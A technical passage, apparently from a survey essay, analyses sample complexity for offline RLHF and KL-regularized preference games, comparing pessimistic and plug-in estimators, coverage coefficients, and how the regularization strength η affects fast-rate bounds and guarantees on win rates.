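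The problem remains if the data come from a different model that never gives D while the reference does. Suppose the reference gives all four responses equally often and η = 5. The regularized equilibrium gives D about 16% of the time in one game and 50% in the other. The gap is at least KL(π̂‖π⋆)/η, because the opponent can play the equilibrium policy π⋆. No single policy is close to both equilibria, so in one of the games the gap is at least 0.029, however many comparisons the learner has. C is infinite here, so Theorem 3 gives no guarantee, which is consistent with this lower bound.

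Responses that are rare in the data can also make C large, because C multiplies the ratios for the two responses in a pair. If D appears in the data a thousandth as often as it does under the reference policy, the pair (D, D) makes C at least a million, even though comparing D with itself is uninformative.

### Distances between language models

In 2024, Ye and colleagues argued that offline coverage is unrealistic for language models. They cited the KL divergence between two Gemma models and the density ratio between an RLHF policy and the policy it was trained from. These two quantities affect different parts of the bound.

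The KL divergence of 456.4 is between the 7-billion-parameter model that produced the responses and the 2-billion-parameter model to be trained. If this is the divergence of the reference from the data model, some response is at least e⁴⁵⁶ times as likely under the reference as under the data model, and C is at least e⁹¹², or about 10³⁹⁶. The models need not be very different to produce such large values, because log-ratios add up over tokens. In a 500-token response, 456.4 is less than one nat per token. A developer can avoid such large values by sampling both responses from the model that will serve as the reference, which makes C equal to 1.

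The density ratio above e²⁵ comes from a paper by Bai and colleagues, and new labels on reference responses do not reduce it. With payoffs in [0, 1], a regularized policy can reach that ratio only if η is at least 25. At η = 25, even the direct proof has a factor of about 3 × 10²³.

The penalty weights that Ye and colleagues used in their own training were also small. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model offline with KL weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which nominally correspond to η = 1, 2 and 10. A separate preference model preferred the trained models to the starting model in 71%, 80% and 88% of comparisons, and they kept the weight of 0.1. Their training loss also averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a response, which in effect divides the weight by the response's length. For a 200-token response, a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.0005, or η = 2,000.

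## Whether pessimism has become unnecessary

The fast-rate theorems for games do not use lower confidence bounds, but all of them keep the KL penalty, which Chen and Zhang call an implicit form of pessimism. If that is right, the theorems replace one form of pessimism with another and do not show that a learner needs none.

### The penalty as a worst case over rewards

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) gives the best argument for calling the penalty pessimism. It shows that, for a single decision-maker, maximizing a penalized reward is equivalent to maximizing the plain reward against an imagined adversary who can change that reward.

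Let Δ(y) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of response y, with negative values for increases. The adversary may choose any Δ that satisfies

Σ π_ref(y) exp(ηΔ(y)) ≤ 1

By convex duality, the most that the adversary can take from a policy π is exactly the KL penalty:

max over allowed Δ of Σ π(y)Δ(y) = (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref)

The adversary achieves this with Δ(y) = (1/η) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which lowers the reward of every response that π gives more often than π_ref does. The penalized value of π is therefore its average reward in the worst allowed case.

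In the earlier two-response game, where A has a reward of 0.2 and B a reward of 0, the optimal policy at η = 5 gives A with probability 0.731. Against this policy, the adversary lowers A's reward by 0.076 and raises B's by 0.124, so both end at 0.124 and the player has no reason to change. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the optimal policy always makes the player indifferent in this way. They also show that a stronger penalty gives the adversary more options, correcting earlier plots that suggested the opposite.

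Ye and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm also optimizes for the worst case among preference models consistent with the data. More data shrinks that set of models but does not restrict the adversary. After a million comparisons of A and B, the standard error of the estimated win rate is about 0.0005, but the adversary can still take 0.076 from A.

The adversary's options may also fail to include the errors that the learner actually makes. If r̂ is the fitted reward and r the true one, the most by which any policy's penalized estimate can exceed its true average reward is

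(1/η) log Σ π_ref(y) exp(η(r̂(y) − r(y)))

Suppose r̂ is 0.5 too high on responses that the reference policy produces 0.006% of the time, and correct on all others. The excess is then 0.00013 at η = 5 and 0.26 at η = 40. In this example, only the stronger penalty (η = 5) gives an almost valid lower bound on the plain reward.

The fast-rate theorems, however, measure error in the penalized objective. A policy's estimated and true values then include the same KL penalty, so their difference is the average of r̂ − r under the policy, which can be positive. The KL penalty can therefore act as pessimism about the plain reward, but it does not offset overestimation of the penalized value. To offset that, the learner has to subtract something more.

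### KL as a measure of uncertainty

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that a KL penalty is too weak even for protecting the plain reward, and that the χ² divergence works better. The paper defines χ²(π‖π_ref) as half the average of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² over responses from the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π|r̂ − r| ≤ √(1 + 2χ²(π‖π_ref)) × √(E_ref[(r̂ − r)²])

The last factor is the typical error on reference data, so χ² limits how much that error can grow under another policy. KL grows too slowly to provide this limit. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability 1/1,000 has a KL divergence of 6.9 and a χ² divergence of about 500. If the reference probability is 1/1,000,000, KL only doubles to 13.8, while χ² rises to about 500,000.

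The paper gives an example with one prompt, four responses and n comparisons between reference responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a₁ | 1/(2n) | 1 |
| a₂ | 1/(2n) | 0 |
| a₃ | the rest | 0 |

The learner knows everything except which of a₁ and a₂ is the good one. With about 13% probability, neither appears in the data, and the learner may wrongly guess a₂. No method can reliably find a₁ in that case, but a good method should still do about as well as always answering a₀.

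With n = 1,000 and η = √n ≈ 32, the KL-penalized policy chooses the worthless a₂ more than 99.9% of the time. Under the paper's penalty, the sum of χ² and KL, the policy chooses a₂ only 0.8% of the time and earns within 0.004 of a₀. Strengthening the KL penalty to η = 7 would also help, bringing the KL policy within 0.03 of a₀. The paper uses a more elaborate construction to show that KL can fail at every η.

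Setting η = √n makes the penalty's weight fall as 1/√n, so this form of caution shrinks as data accumulate. In the example, the KL policy stops being safe once η reaches about 2 log n, and √n soon exceeds that threshold as n grows.

The paper also tests the two penalties on a text-summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model. It compares direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a KL-penalized policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, with a version that uses the χ² penalty. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline:

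| Penalty weight | Training passes | χ² win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The χ² version tolerates long training and small weights much better. But at the same weight it stays closer to the reference policy, so some of this advantage may come from a stronger penalty. At each method's best setting in the table, the difference is within the margin of error.

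A better penalty does not remove the need for coverage in games. In the paper's four-response counterexample, the data never contain response D, and every algorithm fails on the unpenalized game. But the paper proves a slow-rate guarantee for a self-play version of its method under a condition weaker than unilateral coverage. The condition is that some nearly best reply to the learned policy is close to the reference policy in χ² divergence.

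### Pessimism at the fast rate

In one-player problems, theorists have proved the fast rate both with and without pessimism, which makes it possible to see what pessimism adds. Zhao and colleagues proved the first pessimistic version in their 2025 paper. Rewards lie in [0, 1], the data come from the reference policy, and the learner chooses among N candidate reward functions. The algorithm, KL-PCB, has three steps:

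1. Fit a reward r̄ to the data by least squares.
2. Subtract a confidence width w(x, y) from r̄(x, y) at every response.
3. Return the softmax policy for the reduced reward, π̂(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(η(r̄(x, y) − w(x, y))).

The width w is the extrapolation factor D(x, y) times about √(43 log(2N/δ)/n). With one prompt, N = 1,000,000 candidates, δ = 0.05, n = 100,000 records, and each reward estimated separately, w is 0.12 for a response that the reference gives half the time. For a response that it gives 1% of the time, w is 0.86, almost the full range of the reward.

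The proof starts from the lemma in the group's 2024 paper. The lemma bounds the loss by η times the average squared reward error under π_f, the softmax policy for some reward between the true reward and the learner's. A plug-in estimator needs data that cover π_f.

With pessimism, the error Δ = (r̄ − w) − r is negative or zero everywhere, with high probability. Let π_γ be the softmax policy for the reward r + γΔ. As γ goes from 0 to 1, this policy moves from the optimal policy π⋆ to the learned policy π̂, and

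d/dγ E_{π_γ}[Δ²] = η × covariance of Δ² and Δ under π_γ

For negative numbers, a larger square means a smaller number, so the covariance is at most zero. The average squared error is therefore largest at π⋆, and

loss of π̂ ≤ η E_π⋆[Δ²]

The softmax gives less probability to the responses that the learner underrates most, so the largest errors get less weight. They get more weight if the learner overrates responses instead.

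Suppose the reference gives response R 1% of the time and response M 99% of the time, and both have a reward of 0.5, so that π⋆ = π_ref. The table shows the loss when the learner misjudges R by 0.5 and judges M correctly:

| η | R overrated | R underrated | η E_π⋆[Δ²] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0017 | 0.0009 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.0014 | 0.0125 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.0010 | 0.025 |

Overrating R causes about two hundred times as much loss as underrating it by the same amount at η = 10, but only twice as much at η = 1. Pessimism can therefore help much less when the penalty is strong.

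Since |Δ| is at most 2w, the loss is at most 4η E_π⋆[w²]. The number of samples needed for a loss of ε is then of order

η D²_π⋆ log N / ε

up to logarithmic factors, where D²_π⋆ is the average of D² under the optimal policy. The plug-in bound has the same form but uses the largest D² at any response.

Some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. For η above about 2.8 and any C between 2 and e^(η/4), Zhao and colleagues construct problems where the optimal policy has a density ratio of at most C, yet every algorithm needs on the order of ηC log N/ε samples once ε is small. In these problems, the reference policy gives one of two responses with probability 1/C. The rare response's reward is higher by about log(C − 1)/η, which offsets its rarity, so the optimal policy gives each response about half the time. Only about 1/C of the records concern the rare response, so the learner needs C times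 as much data to estimate its reward.

The two bounds do not match exactly, because D²_π⋆ can be larger or smaller than C. In one of the paper's examples, D²_π⋆ is about C times the number of features, and in another it stays constant as C grows.

The slow rate of earlier pessimistic algorithms therefore came from their proofs, not from pessimism itself. In one-player problems, the curvature of the KL penalty gives the fast rate, and pessimism means the data need to cover only a single policy.

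Zhao and colleagues extend the method to Bradley–Terry comparisons, which determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Their printed definition of D² for this case lets the constant differ between responses, which would make every width zero, but the proof needs one constant per prompt. Zhao and colleagues exclude general preference models, where preferences may be cyclic.

### Where the plug-in estimator fails

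Liu shows that the plug-in estimator can do worse than pessimism, which a better upper bound for pessimism would not prove by itself. The example has one decision followed by a stream of rewards. The reference policy takes a main action half the time and splits the other half equally among m rare actions. The main action leads to a good state with probability 3/4, and each rare action leads there with probability 1/2.

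The plug-in estimator fails for the same reason as in the earlier comparison example. A one-step version with rewards of 0 or 1 shows how pessimism helps. Suppose there are 10,000 rare responses, 10,000 records from the reference policy, and η = 40. About 1,700 rare responses appear at least once and succeed every time, so the learner estimates their reward as 1, compared with about 0.75 for the main response. The learned policy chooses one of these rare responses more than 99.9% of the time. Its loss is about 0.29, compared with 0.11 for the reference policy.

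A pessimistic learner avoids this. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all 10,001 responses at once, gives the main response a lower bound of about 0.72. A rare response would need at least seven records, all successes, to have a lower bound above zero, and any rare response is very unlikely to have that many. The pessimistic policy therefore almost always gives the main response, and its loss is about a millionth.

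Liu's theorem shows that the plug-in's average loss is at least 9% of the range of total reward, even though the data cover the optimal policy well. With total reward scaled to [0, 1], the theorem requires η to be at least 35 and to grow with the logarithm of the sample size. The pessimistic estimator's loss on the same problems tends to zero.

The number of rare actions also grows with the sample size. On any fixed problem, every action eventually appears in the data often enough for the plug-in estimator to learn. Liu also cites a 2021 result by Xiao and colleagues that, for problems without a penalty, greedy choice is as good as pessimism in the worst case over all problems, up to constants. Pessimism does better on problems where the data cover the optimal policy well and many other actions poorly.

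Liu notes that the example concerns observed rewards rather than comparisons. A comparison gives the learner information about two responses at once, and in a game the value of a response can depend on the opponent.

### Games that split into one-player problems

The papers on preference games do not make the following argument, but it takes only a few lines. Suppose a reward r in [0, 1] determines the preferences through

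P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1/2 + (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))/2

The Bradley–Terry model has approximately this linear form, with a different scale, when reward differences are small. Averaging over both players' responses gives

J(π₁, π₂) = 1/2 + V(π₁) − V(π₂), where V(π) = E_π[r]/2 − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref)

As in the two-response game, each player has a separate one-player problem, and the one-sided gap of π̂ is V(π⋆) − V(π̂).

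Now take one prompt, and let h = r̂ − r be the error in the fitted reward. The error in the fitted preference between y and y′ is (h(y) − h(y′))/2. Under unilateral coverage with coefficient C_uni, for every response y,

E_{y′∼π⋆}[(h(y) − h(y′))²] ≤ C_uni E_data[(h(y₁) − h(y₂))²]

By Jensen's inequality, the left-hand side is at least (h(y) − h̄)², where h̄ is the average of h under π⋆. Subtracting h̄ from the fitted reward does not change the policy, so the data must determine the reward accurately at every response, including those the equilibrium policy rarely gives, and unilateral coverage amounts to all-policy coverage.

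Under all-policy coverage, the plug-in estimator already had a fast rate for one player from the 2024 analysis by Zhao and colleagues. Here the softmax bound gives

one-sided gap ≤ (η/2) C_uni E_data[(P̂ − P)²]

There is no η³ term because neither player responds to a change in the other. Pessimism was therefore already unnecessary in these games before Zhang and colleagues proved their theorem. Their theorem is new only for games where the best response depends on the opponent, as it does with cyclic preferences.

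Pessimism would still reduce the data requirement in separable games. Suppose the reference policy produces the data, all rewards are equal, and there are 1,000 responses, the rarest of which appears once in a million samples. If the learner estimates each reward separately, the squared error at the rarest response can be about a million times the variance of h on the data. Averaged over responses from π⋆, the factor is 999. The plug-in bound above depends on the factor of a million, while a one-player pessimistic bound depends on the average. Measuring coverage from the reference also avoids the factor of a million, but the constants are then exponential in η.

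### Pessimism against an opponent

As of December 2026, no published theorem appears to combine pessimism with the fast rate in general preference games. Zhang and colleagues, Chen and Zhang, and Chen and colleagues proved fast rates without pessimism. Ye and colleagues used pessimism, but their theorem has the slow rate.

The one-player proof does not carry over directly because it requires the learner to underrate every response. A lower bound on the preference model lowers each response's value against a fixed opponent. But the opponent in the pessimistic game plays differently from the equilibrium opponent, which can raise the value of some responses. The errors then no longer all have the same sign, so the covariance argument fails.

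Tightening the slow-rate proof is also difficult. The proof bounds how much the learner undervalues π⋆, an amount linear in the estimation error, and drops a negative term for how much it undervalues π̂. These two terms nearly cancel when the policies are close, so a fast-rate proof would need to keep both. But the second term depends on errors under the learned policy, and pessimism was originally meant to remove the need to cover that policy.

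Pessimism also leads to different behaviour in a game than in a one-player problem. In a separable game, an opponent who knows the true reward can play the best policy for it. A player's worst case over rewards and opponents is therefore their policy's largest possible regret (its shortfall from the best policy) rather than its lowest possible reward. A one-player pessimist avoids responses with uncertain rewards, while a player who wants to limit regret may sometimes give them in case they are good.

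The earlier comparison example, with 1,000 rare responses that usually lose to M, shows the difference. At η = 40, the plug-in policy has a gap of about 0.26. Ye and colleagues' version-space algorithm has too little data on each rare response to exclude any candidate model, so it must allow for the possibility that the rare responses beat M and that the opponent will use them. Its policy gives rare responses about 12% of the time and has a gap of about 0.045, which is much smaller than the plug-in policy's gap but larger than the reference policy's.

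With a strong penalty, pessimism may not help even in the single-player setting. Liu simulated a multi-step problem with a penalty equivalent to η = 1/8 for total reward in [0, 1], and the plug-in estimator lost less than both pessimistic estimators. Liu does not treat this as evidence about the general case and leaves open whether pessimism is ever needed when the penalty is strong.

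## How strong the regularization must be for the fast rate

In one-player problems, the penalty is strong enough for the fast rate when η is below about 1/ε, where ε is the error the learner aims for. For an error of 0.01, any η up to about 100 is small enough. Ji and colleagues proved this for problems where the learner estimates the reward of every response separately, and their upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors. For preference games, the known bounds still differ in how fast the sample size grows with η.

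### Two regimes for one player

Suppose there are S prompts with A possible responses each, rewards lie in [0, 1], and the reference policy produces the data. Let C be the largest density ratio between the optimal policy and the reference policy. Ji and colleagues analyse a tabular version of the pessimistic algorithm KL-PCB, which subtracts a width b from each response's average observed reward. This width shrinks as one over the square root of the number of records.

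Let B be the average of b² under the optimal policy. Up to logarithms, b² is one over the number of times a response appears in the data. The optimal policy gives no response more than C times as often as the reference does, so each of the SA prompt–response pairs adds at most about C/n to B, which is therefore at most about SAC/n. The proof then bounds the loss of the same learned policy in two ways:

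loss ≤ 4ηB and loss ≤ 2√B

The bound 4ηB uses the curvature of the penalty. The bound 2√B ignores the curvature and uses only the fact that the learner underrates each response by at most 2b. Inserting the size of B gives

- an error of order ηSAC/n while η is below about √(n/(SAC))
- an error of order √(SAC/n) when η is above it

The algorithm is the same in both cases, so the learner doesn't need to know which one applies. Liu writes the result as a number of samples, of order

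SAC / (ε max{ε, 1/η})

With one prompt, 100 responses, C = 3 and η = 10, the two error bounds meet at 30,000 records, where both equal 0.1 if we ignore constants and logarithms. With three million records, the fast bound is 0.001 and the slow one is 0.01. In general, the bounds meet at an error of 1/η, the weight of the penalty.

For a fixed ε, the penalty reduces the number of samples by a factor of 1/(ηε). At ε = 0.01, this factor is 100 for η = 1, 10 for η = 10 and 2 for η = 50. The reference policy itself has a loss of at most η/8, so a learner who wants an error of 0.01 needs no data once η is below 0.08.

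### The problems behind the lower bounds

To show that no algorithm can beat these rates, Ji and colleagues construct different problems for strong and weak penalties.

When the penalty is strong, the lower bound comes from a problem in which many rewards are hard to estimate at once. The reference policy gives one common response with probability 1 − 1/C and splits the rest evenly among the other responses. Each of these rare responses has a reward of either 1/2 + Δ or 1/2 − Δ, unknown to the learner. The common response has a reward lower by about log(C − 1)/η, so the optimal policy puts about half its probability on the rare responses. Each rare response appears in only about n/(AC) records, so the learner can't detect a Δ of order √(AC/n). It therefore misjudges a constant fraction of the rare responses. Each mistake adds about ηΔ²/A to the suboptimality, for a total of about ηΔ², or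 ηAC/n.

In a simpler case, suppose the reference policy gives each of 100 responses equally often, and each has a success rate near one half. With 10,000 records, each estimated success rate has a standard error of 0.05. At η = 5, the Taylor formula gives the plug-in policy a loss of about 0.006. If the learner already knew 90 of the 100 rewards, the loss would be about a tenth of that, because the errors add up across responses.

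For a weak penalty, Ji and colleagues use problems in which many responses tie for best. Half of the rare responses are better than the others by Δ. Swapping a good response with a bad one gives a problem that is hard to distinguish from the original using the data, so a learner that often gives a response when it is good must also give it fairly often when it is bad. By averaging over all such swaps, they show that in some of these problems the learner gives a suboptimal response with at least a fixed probability. The learner loses about Δ with each such mistake, as it would without a penalty.

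In both constructions, Δ is roughly the smallest difference detectable from the data. The proof for strong penalties keeps ηΔ below 0.36, so an undetected difference changes the odds between two responses by a factor of at most about two. The proof for weak penalties requires ηΔ to be at least 24, so the optimal policy almost never gives the worse response.

The slow rate has a factor A that does not appear in Rashidinejad and colleagues' bound for a single decision-maker without a penalty. The difference arises because a KL penalty can make C much smaller. Suppose the reference policy gives 300 responses equally often and 100 of them tie for best. Without a penalty, the learner may always give one of the 100, and that policy has a density ratio of 300. Under even a very weak KL penalty, the optimal policy spreads evenly over all 100 and has a density ratio of only 3. The smaller C therefore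 leaves out much of the difficulty, which the factor A accounts for.

Ties also make the unpenalized problem easier, because finding any one of the best responses is enough. Ji and colleagues prove that when K of the A responses are worse than the best and the data are uniform, the worst-case loss is of order K/√(An), up to logarithms. With 300 responses, this is about 17/√n if only one is best and 12/√n if 100 are tied for best.

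### From rewards to comparisons

The papers on preference games do not give a matching lower bound for games with many responses. Ji and colleagues' theorem for strong penalties implies such a bound, because a learner with numerical rewards can use them to generate comparisons.

Take a problem with one prompt and rewards of 0 or 1, where r(a) is the probability that response a earns 1. Pair up the records. In each pair, mark the response with the higher observed reward as preferred, and toss a coin if the rewards are equal. Response a then beats response b with probability

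r(a)(1 − r(b)) + ½[r(a)r(b) + (1 − r(a))(1 − r(b))] = 1/2 + (r(a) − r(b))/2

These are exactly the preferences of a separable game, in which each player faces a one-player problem. A learner with 2n reward records can therefore run any preference-game algorithm on n comparisons and use the policy it returns.

The one-sided gap of that policy is its loss in the objective E_π[r]/2 − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref). This is half of E_π[r] − (2/η) KL(π‖π_ref), the reward objective at inverse temperature η/2. So the game with n comparisons is no easier than the reward problem with 2n records at inverse temperature η/2, except that its losses are half as large. The optimal policy is the same in both, so C is too. Substituting these values into the lower bound gives

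average one-sided gap ≥ constant × ηAC/(n log A)

for every algorithm, on at least one game of this kind. The conditions for payoffs in [0, 1] are:

- One prompt, at least 65 possible responses, and data from the reference policy.
- η above 8 log 2, or about 5.5.
- C greater than 2 and at most e^(η/8).
- n at least of order η²AC/log A.

Ji and colleagues' construction for 65 or more responses uses 0/1 rewards and a single prompt, as the coin toss requires. After the conversion, the constant from their proof is less than one ten-millionth. The result therefore shows how the number of comparisons must grow with η, A and C, but gives almost no information about how large that number is.

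Pairing would be harder with several prompts, because both records in a pair must concern the same prompt. The learner can draw a prompt for each comparison itself and then use up two records with that prompt. If every prompt appears often enough, about four records per comparison suffice, so only the constant changes.

The lower bound for weak penalties does not transfer directly through the coin toss, because most of its proof uses rewards with Gaussian noise. Comparing two such rewards gives a win probability that is not linear in r(a) − r(b), so the game no longer separates in the same way. Zhao and colleagues' 2024 lower bound for two responses applies to games and makes the slow rate unavoidable when η is above about 1/ε, but it does not involve coverage. Their 2025 lower bound for a single player includes C and lacks only the factor A.

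### An exponential that no algorithm can avoid

The transfer also answers part of a question that Wu and colleagues left open, which is whether the exponential factors in their bound are fundamental. They measure coverage from the reference policy, and their coefficient equals 1 in all the games above because the reference policy produced the data. Yet C can be as large as e^(η/8) in these games. For small enough ε, every algorithm therefore needs a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as

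ηe^(η/8) / ε

in the worst case over games with a reference coverage coefficient of 1. The earlier example with 1,000 rare responses showed exponential growth only for the plug-in estimator.

The direct proof for the plug-in estimator gives an upper bound proportional to ηe^(2η)/ε, which leaves a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds. At η = 10, the exponential factor is 3.5 in the lower bound and about 500 million in the upper bound. At η = 40, it is about 150 in the lower bound and 6 × 10³⁴ in the upper bound.

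Bounds that measure coverage from the equilibrium already include C, so they need no separate exponential. Zhang and colleagues' upper bound grows as η + η³, while the lower bound grows as η. Chen and colleagues' later theorem for multi-step games gives the same η + η³ for one step, so it does not narrow the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

### When the fast-rate guarantee becomes the better one

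A cubic factor delays the point at which a fast-rate guarantee improves on a slow one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and writing C for whichever coverage coefficient a theorem uses, η³C/n is smaller than √(C/n) only if

n > η⁶C

At η = 10, this threshold is a million times C. If the bound grew linearly in η, n would only need to exceed η²C, which is a hundred times C. The table gives the threshold as a multiple of C for each kind of bound.

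| η | Linear, ηC/n | Cubic, η³C/n | Direct proof, ηe^(2η)C/n | Wu and colleagues, η³e^(8η)C/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 55 | 9 million |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 12,000 | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | 25 | 16,000 | 12 billion | 9 × 10³⁸ |
| 10 | 100 | 1 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10⁷⁵ |

At the threshold for the cubic bound, both guarantees equal 1/η³. For η = 10 this is 0.001, so a developer who accepts a gap of 0.01 gets a better guarantee from the slow rate. With a linear bound and the same η, the fast rate would give the better guarantee for any gap below 0.1.

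The columns can't be used to rank the theorems, because C is defined differently in each theorem. The payoff range also affects the comparison. Zhang and colleagues use payoffs in [−1, 1], and converting to [0, 1] halves their η, which alone divides η⁶ by 64.

More importantly, these thresholds compare the two theorems' upper bounds on the error, not the errors themselves. In the three-person cycle at η = 5, Zhang and colleagues' bound on the one-sided gap was 1.4, while the gap itself was 0.0016. The plug-in estimator could therefore overtake a pessimistic one long before n reaches η⁶C.

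### Is the cubic growth real?

A more direct calculation, which combines Zhang and colleagues' stability bound with the direct proof for reference coverage, shows where cubic growth could come from. Their paper does not combine the two. The calculation assumes a preference game with payoffs in [−1, 1] and a fitted model that satisfies the same symmetry as the true one. As in the direct proof, the gap of the learned policy π̂ is 1/η times the KL divergence between two softmax replies to π̂. The logits of these replies differ by η times the error in each response's average payoff against π̂.

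Now write π̂ as π⋆ + d. The error against π⋆ is at most 𝓔, the unilateral error from the earlier proof. The error against d is at most e_max‖d‖₁, where e_max is the largest error in the fitted payoff of any pair of responses. By the stability bound, the two players' shifts add up to at most 2η𝓔. Both players use the same policy, so ‖d‖₁ is at most η𝓔. The softmax bound then gives

one-sided gap ≤ (η/2)(1 + ηe_max)² × average of 𝓔² over prompts

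If the fitted model is badly wrong about some pair, e_max can be as large as 2 and the factor grows as η³. If every fitted payoff is within 1/η of its true value, the factor is at most 2η. In the cycle example, e_max is 0.1 and the new bound is 0.006 instead of 1.4.

The cubic factor is therefore needed only until the data determine every payoff to within about 1/η. This takes on the order of η²D²_max log N comparisons, where D²_max is the largest extrapolation factor at any pair and N is the number of candidate models. After that, reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of ηC_uni log N/ε comparisons, which is linear in η. Coverage of all pairs adds a term to the sample size instead of multiplying 1/ε, much as in Zhao and colleagues' one-player algorithm with two batches of data.

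The added term can still be very large. If the reference policy produces the data and gives its rarest response once in a million samples, a learner that estimates every pair separately has a D²_max of about 10¹². The linear bound then applies only at sample sizes too large to collect. For smaller datasets, the worst-case error of the plug-in estimator may grow faster than linearly in η.

Any example that proved this would need some pairs far from the equilibrium to be nearly absent from the data, since otherwise e_max would be small. It would also need preferences that make a player's best reply depend on the opponent, because separable games have no η³ term. The games built from rewards above are all separable, so that construction can't give a lower bound above linear growth.

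Liu's results for a single player making many decisions have a similar structure. Let K be the number of state–action pairs, H the effective number of steps and C the coverage of the optimal policy. For small ε, any estimator needs on the order of KCH³/(ε max{ε, 1/η}) samples on some problems. A pessimistic algorithm matches this rate up to logarithmic factors when η is below about 0.7/H and the data come from a fixed distribution. For larger η, where the penalty is weaker, Liu proves the matching rate only once the data include enough samples of every relevant pair.

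### A game with the same two regimes

Among published results for games, Lee and colleagues' comes closest to linear growth. Their basic inequality holds for any estimate of the preferences, whatever method produced it. For a single prompt, give each response its own feature, so that their model includes every preference game with a finite list of responses. With a KL penalty and payoffs in [0, 1], the inequality becomes

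one-sided gap ≤ (2η + 1) × E_{y∼π̂} Σ_{y′} (P̂(y ≻ y′) − P(y ≻ y′))²

The factor is linear in η even when preferences are cyclic. However, the errors are for the learned policy's responses against every possible opponent response, so the data must cover much more than the equilibrium.

Lee and colleagues' explore-then-commit algorithm first collects comparisons, then fits the preferences once and keeps the resulting policy for the remaining rounds. They bound its total loss over T rounds by the smaller of √(ηrT)/C_min² and r^(1/3)T^(2/3)/C_min^(4/3), up to logarithmic factors. Here the preference matrix has rank at most 2r, and C_min measures how much the exploratory responses vary in the direction where they vary least.

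Working backwards, these are the totals that result if the gap after n exploratory comparisons is about

min{ηX/n, √(X/n)}, with X = r/C_min⁴

This has the same form as Ji and colleagues' one-player result, with X in place of SAC, and the fast rate again begins when the gap falls below about 1/η. But 1/C_min is at least the number of features, so with 100 responses and a separate feature for each, X is at least 100 million, whereas the best possible SAC for one prompt and 100 responses is 100.

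As of December 2026, no published theorem appears to prove or rule out linear growth in η under unilateral coverage alone.

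## What a regularized guarantee says about the original preferences

How sample complexity grows with η matters most to a developer who cares about the original game, because approaching that game requires a large η. For example, in a variant of the earlier two-response game, people prefer A to B with probability 0.7, but the reference policy answers A only 1% of the time. Payoffs lie in [0, 1].

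Without the penalty, the equilibrium is to always answer A. With it, the equilibrium multiplies the reference odds of A by e^(0.2η):

| Policy | Probability of A | Density ratio for A | Win rate against "always A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1% | 1 | 30.2% |
| Equilibrium, η = 5 | 2.7% | 2.7 | 30.5% |
| Equilibrium, η = 20 | 35.5% | 35.5 | 37.1% |
| Equilibrium, η = 50 | 99.6% | 99.6 | 49.9% |
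| Equilibrium, no penalty | 100% | 100 | 50% |

At η = 5, data from the reference policy cover the regularized equilibrium policy well, with a density ratio of only 2.7. The ratio is small because the policy still answers B almost every time, but this also keeps it far from the original equilibrium and makes it lose often to always answering A. At η = 50, the policy has nearly reached the original equilibrium, and the ratio is back near 100.

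More data would not help at η = 5. Ten thousand comparisons of reference responses include about 198 between A and B, enough to estimate A's win rate of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.033. That leaves little doubt that people prefer A, but a learner who solves the penalized game perfectly still answers A only 2.7% of the time. The reference policy's gap in J is just 0.0014, so the regularized measure leaves almost no room for improvement, even though always answering A beats the reference policy in 69.8% of comparisons.

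Some coverage coefficients stay high even under the strong penalty. The coefficient in Ye and colleagues' theorem is about 48 at η = 5 and 50 at η = 50, because it allows an opponent who always answers A, no matter how large that opponent's penalty is.

### From the penalized game to win rates

A small regularized gap still implies something about plain win rates. If the one-sided gap of π̂ is at most ε, then J(π̂, π₂) is at least 1/2 − ε for every rival π₂. Writing out J and moving the penalties to the other side gives

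P(π̂ ≻ π₂) ≥ 1/2 − ε + (1/η) KL(π̂‖π_ref) − (1/η) KL(π₂‖π_ref)

The learned policy's own divergence can't be negative, so

P(π̂ ≻ π₂) ≥ 1/2 − ε − (1/η) KL(π₂‖π_ref)

This guarantee weakens as the rival policy's KL divergence from the reference policy grows. With η = 50 and ε = 0.01, a rival with a divergence of 1 wins at most 53% of comparisons, and one with a divergence of 5 wins at most 61%. The inequality sets no limit at a divergence of 25, or for a rival that uses a response the reference never gives.

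One natural rival samples 16 responses from the reference policy and submits the best. It produces any given response at most 16 times as often as the reference does, so its KL divergence from the reference is at most log 16, or about 2.8, and it wins at most 57% of the time. The regularized guarantee may be adequate for a developer who worries mainly about such rivals.

Dropping the term for π̂ can weaken the guarantee considerably. In the 1% game at η = 50, the shorter inequality guarantees the exact equilibrium policy a win rate of only 40.8% against always answering A, while the longer one guarantees 49.9%, which is the true win rate. Developers can use the longer version in practice because they can estimate KL(π̂‖π_ref) by sampling from the learned policy. At η = 5 both lower bounds are negative, so neither is useful.

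### How weak the penalty has to be

Ye and colleagues observe that π̂ wins at least 1/2 − ε of its comparisons against any rival once η is large enough to ignore the KL terms. The inequality gives a sufficient value of η. If p is the smallest positive probability that the reference policy gives to any response, then a rival confined to the reference's responses has a divergence of at most L = log(1/p). Setting η = 2L/ε therefore limits the loss from the penalty to ε/2 and leaves ε/2 for the learning error.

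In the 1% game, L is 4.6, so an error of 0.05 requires η = 184. For a language model, a 500-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token makes L at least 500, so the same error requires η to be at least 20,000.

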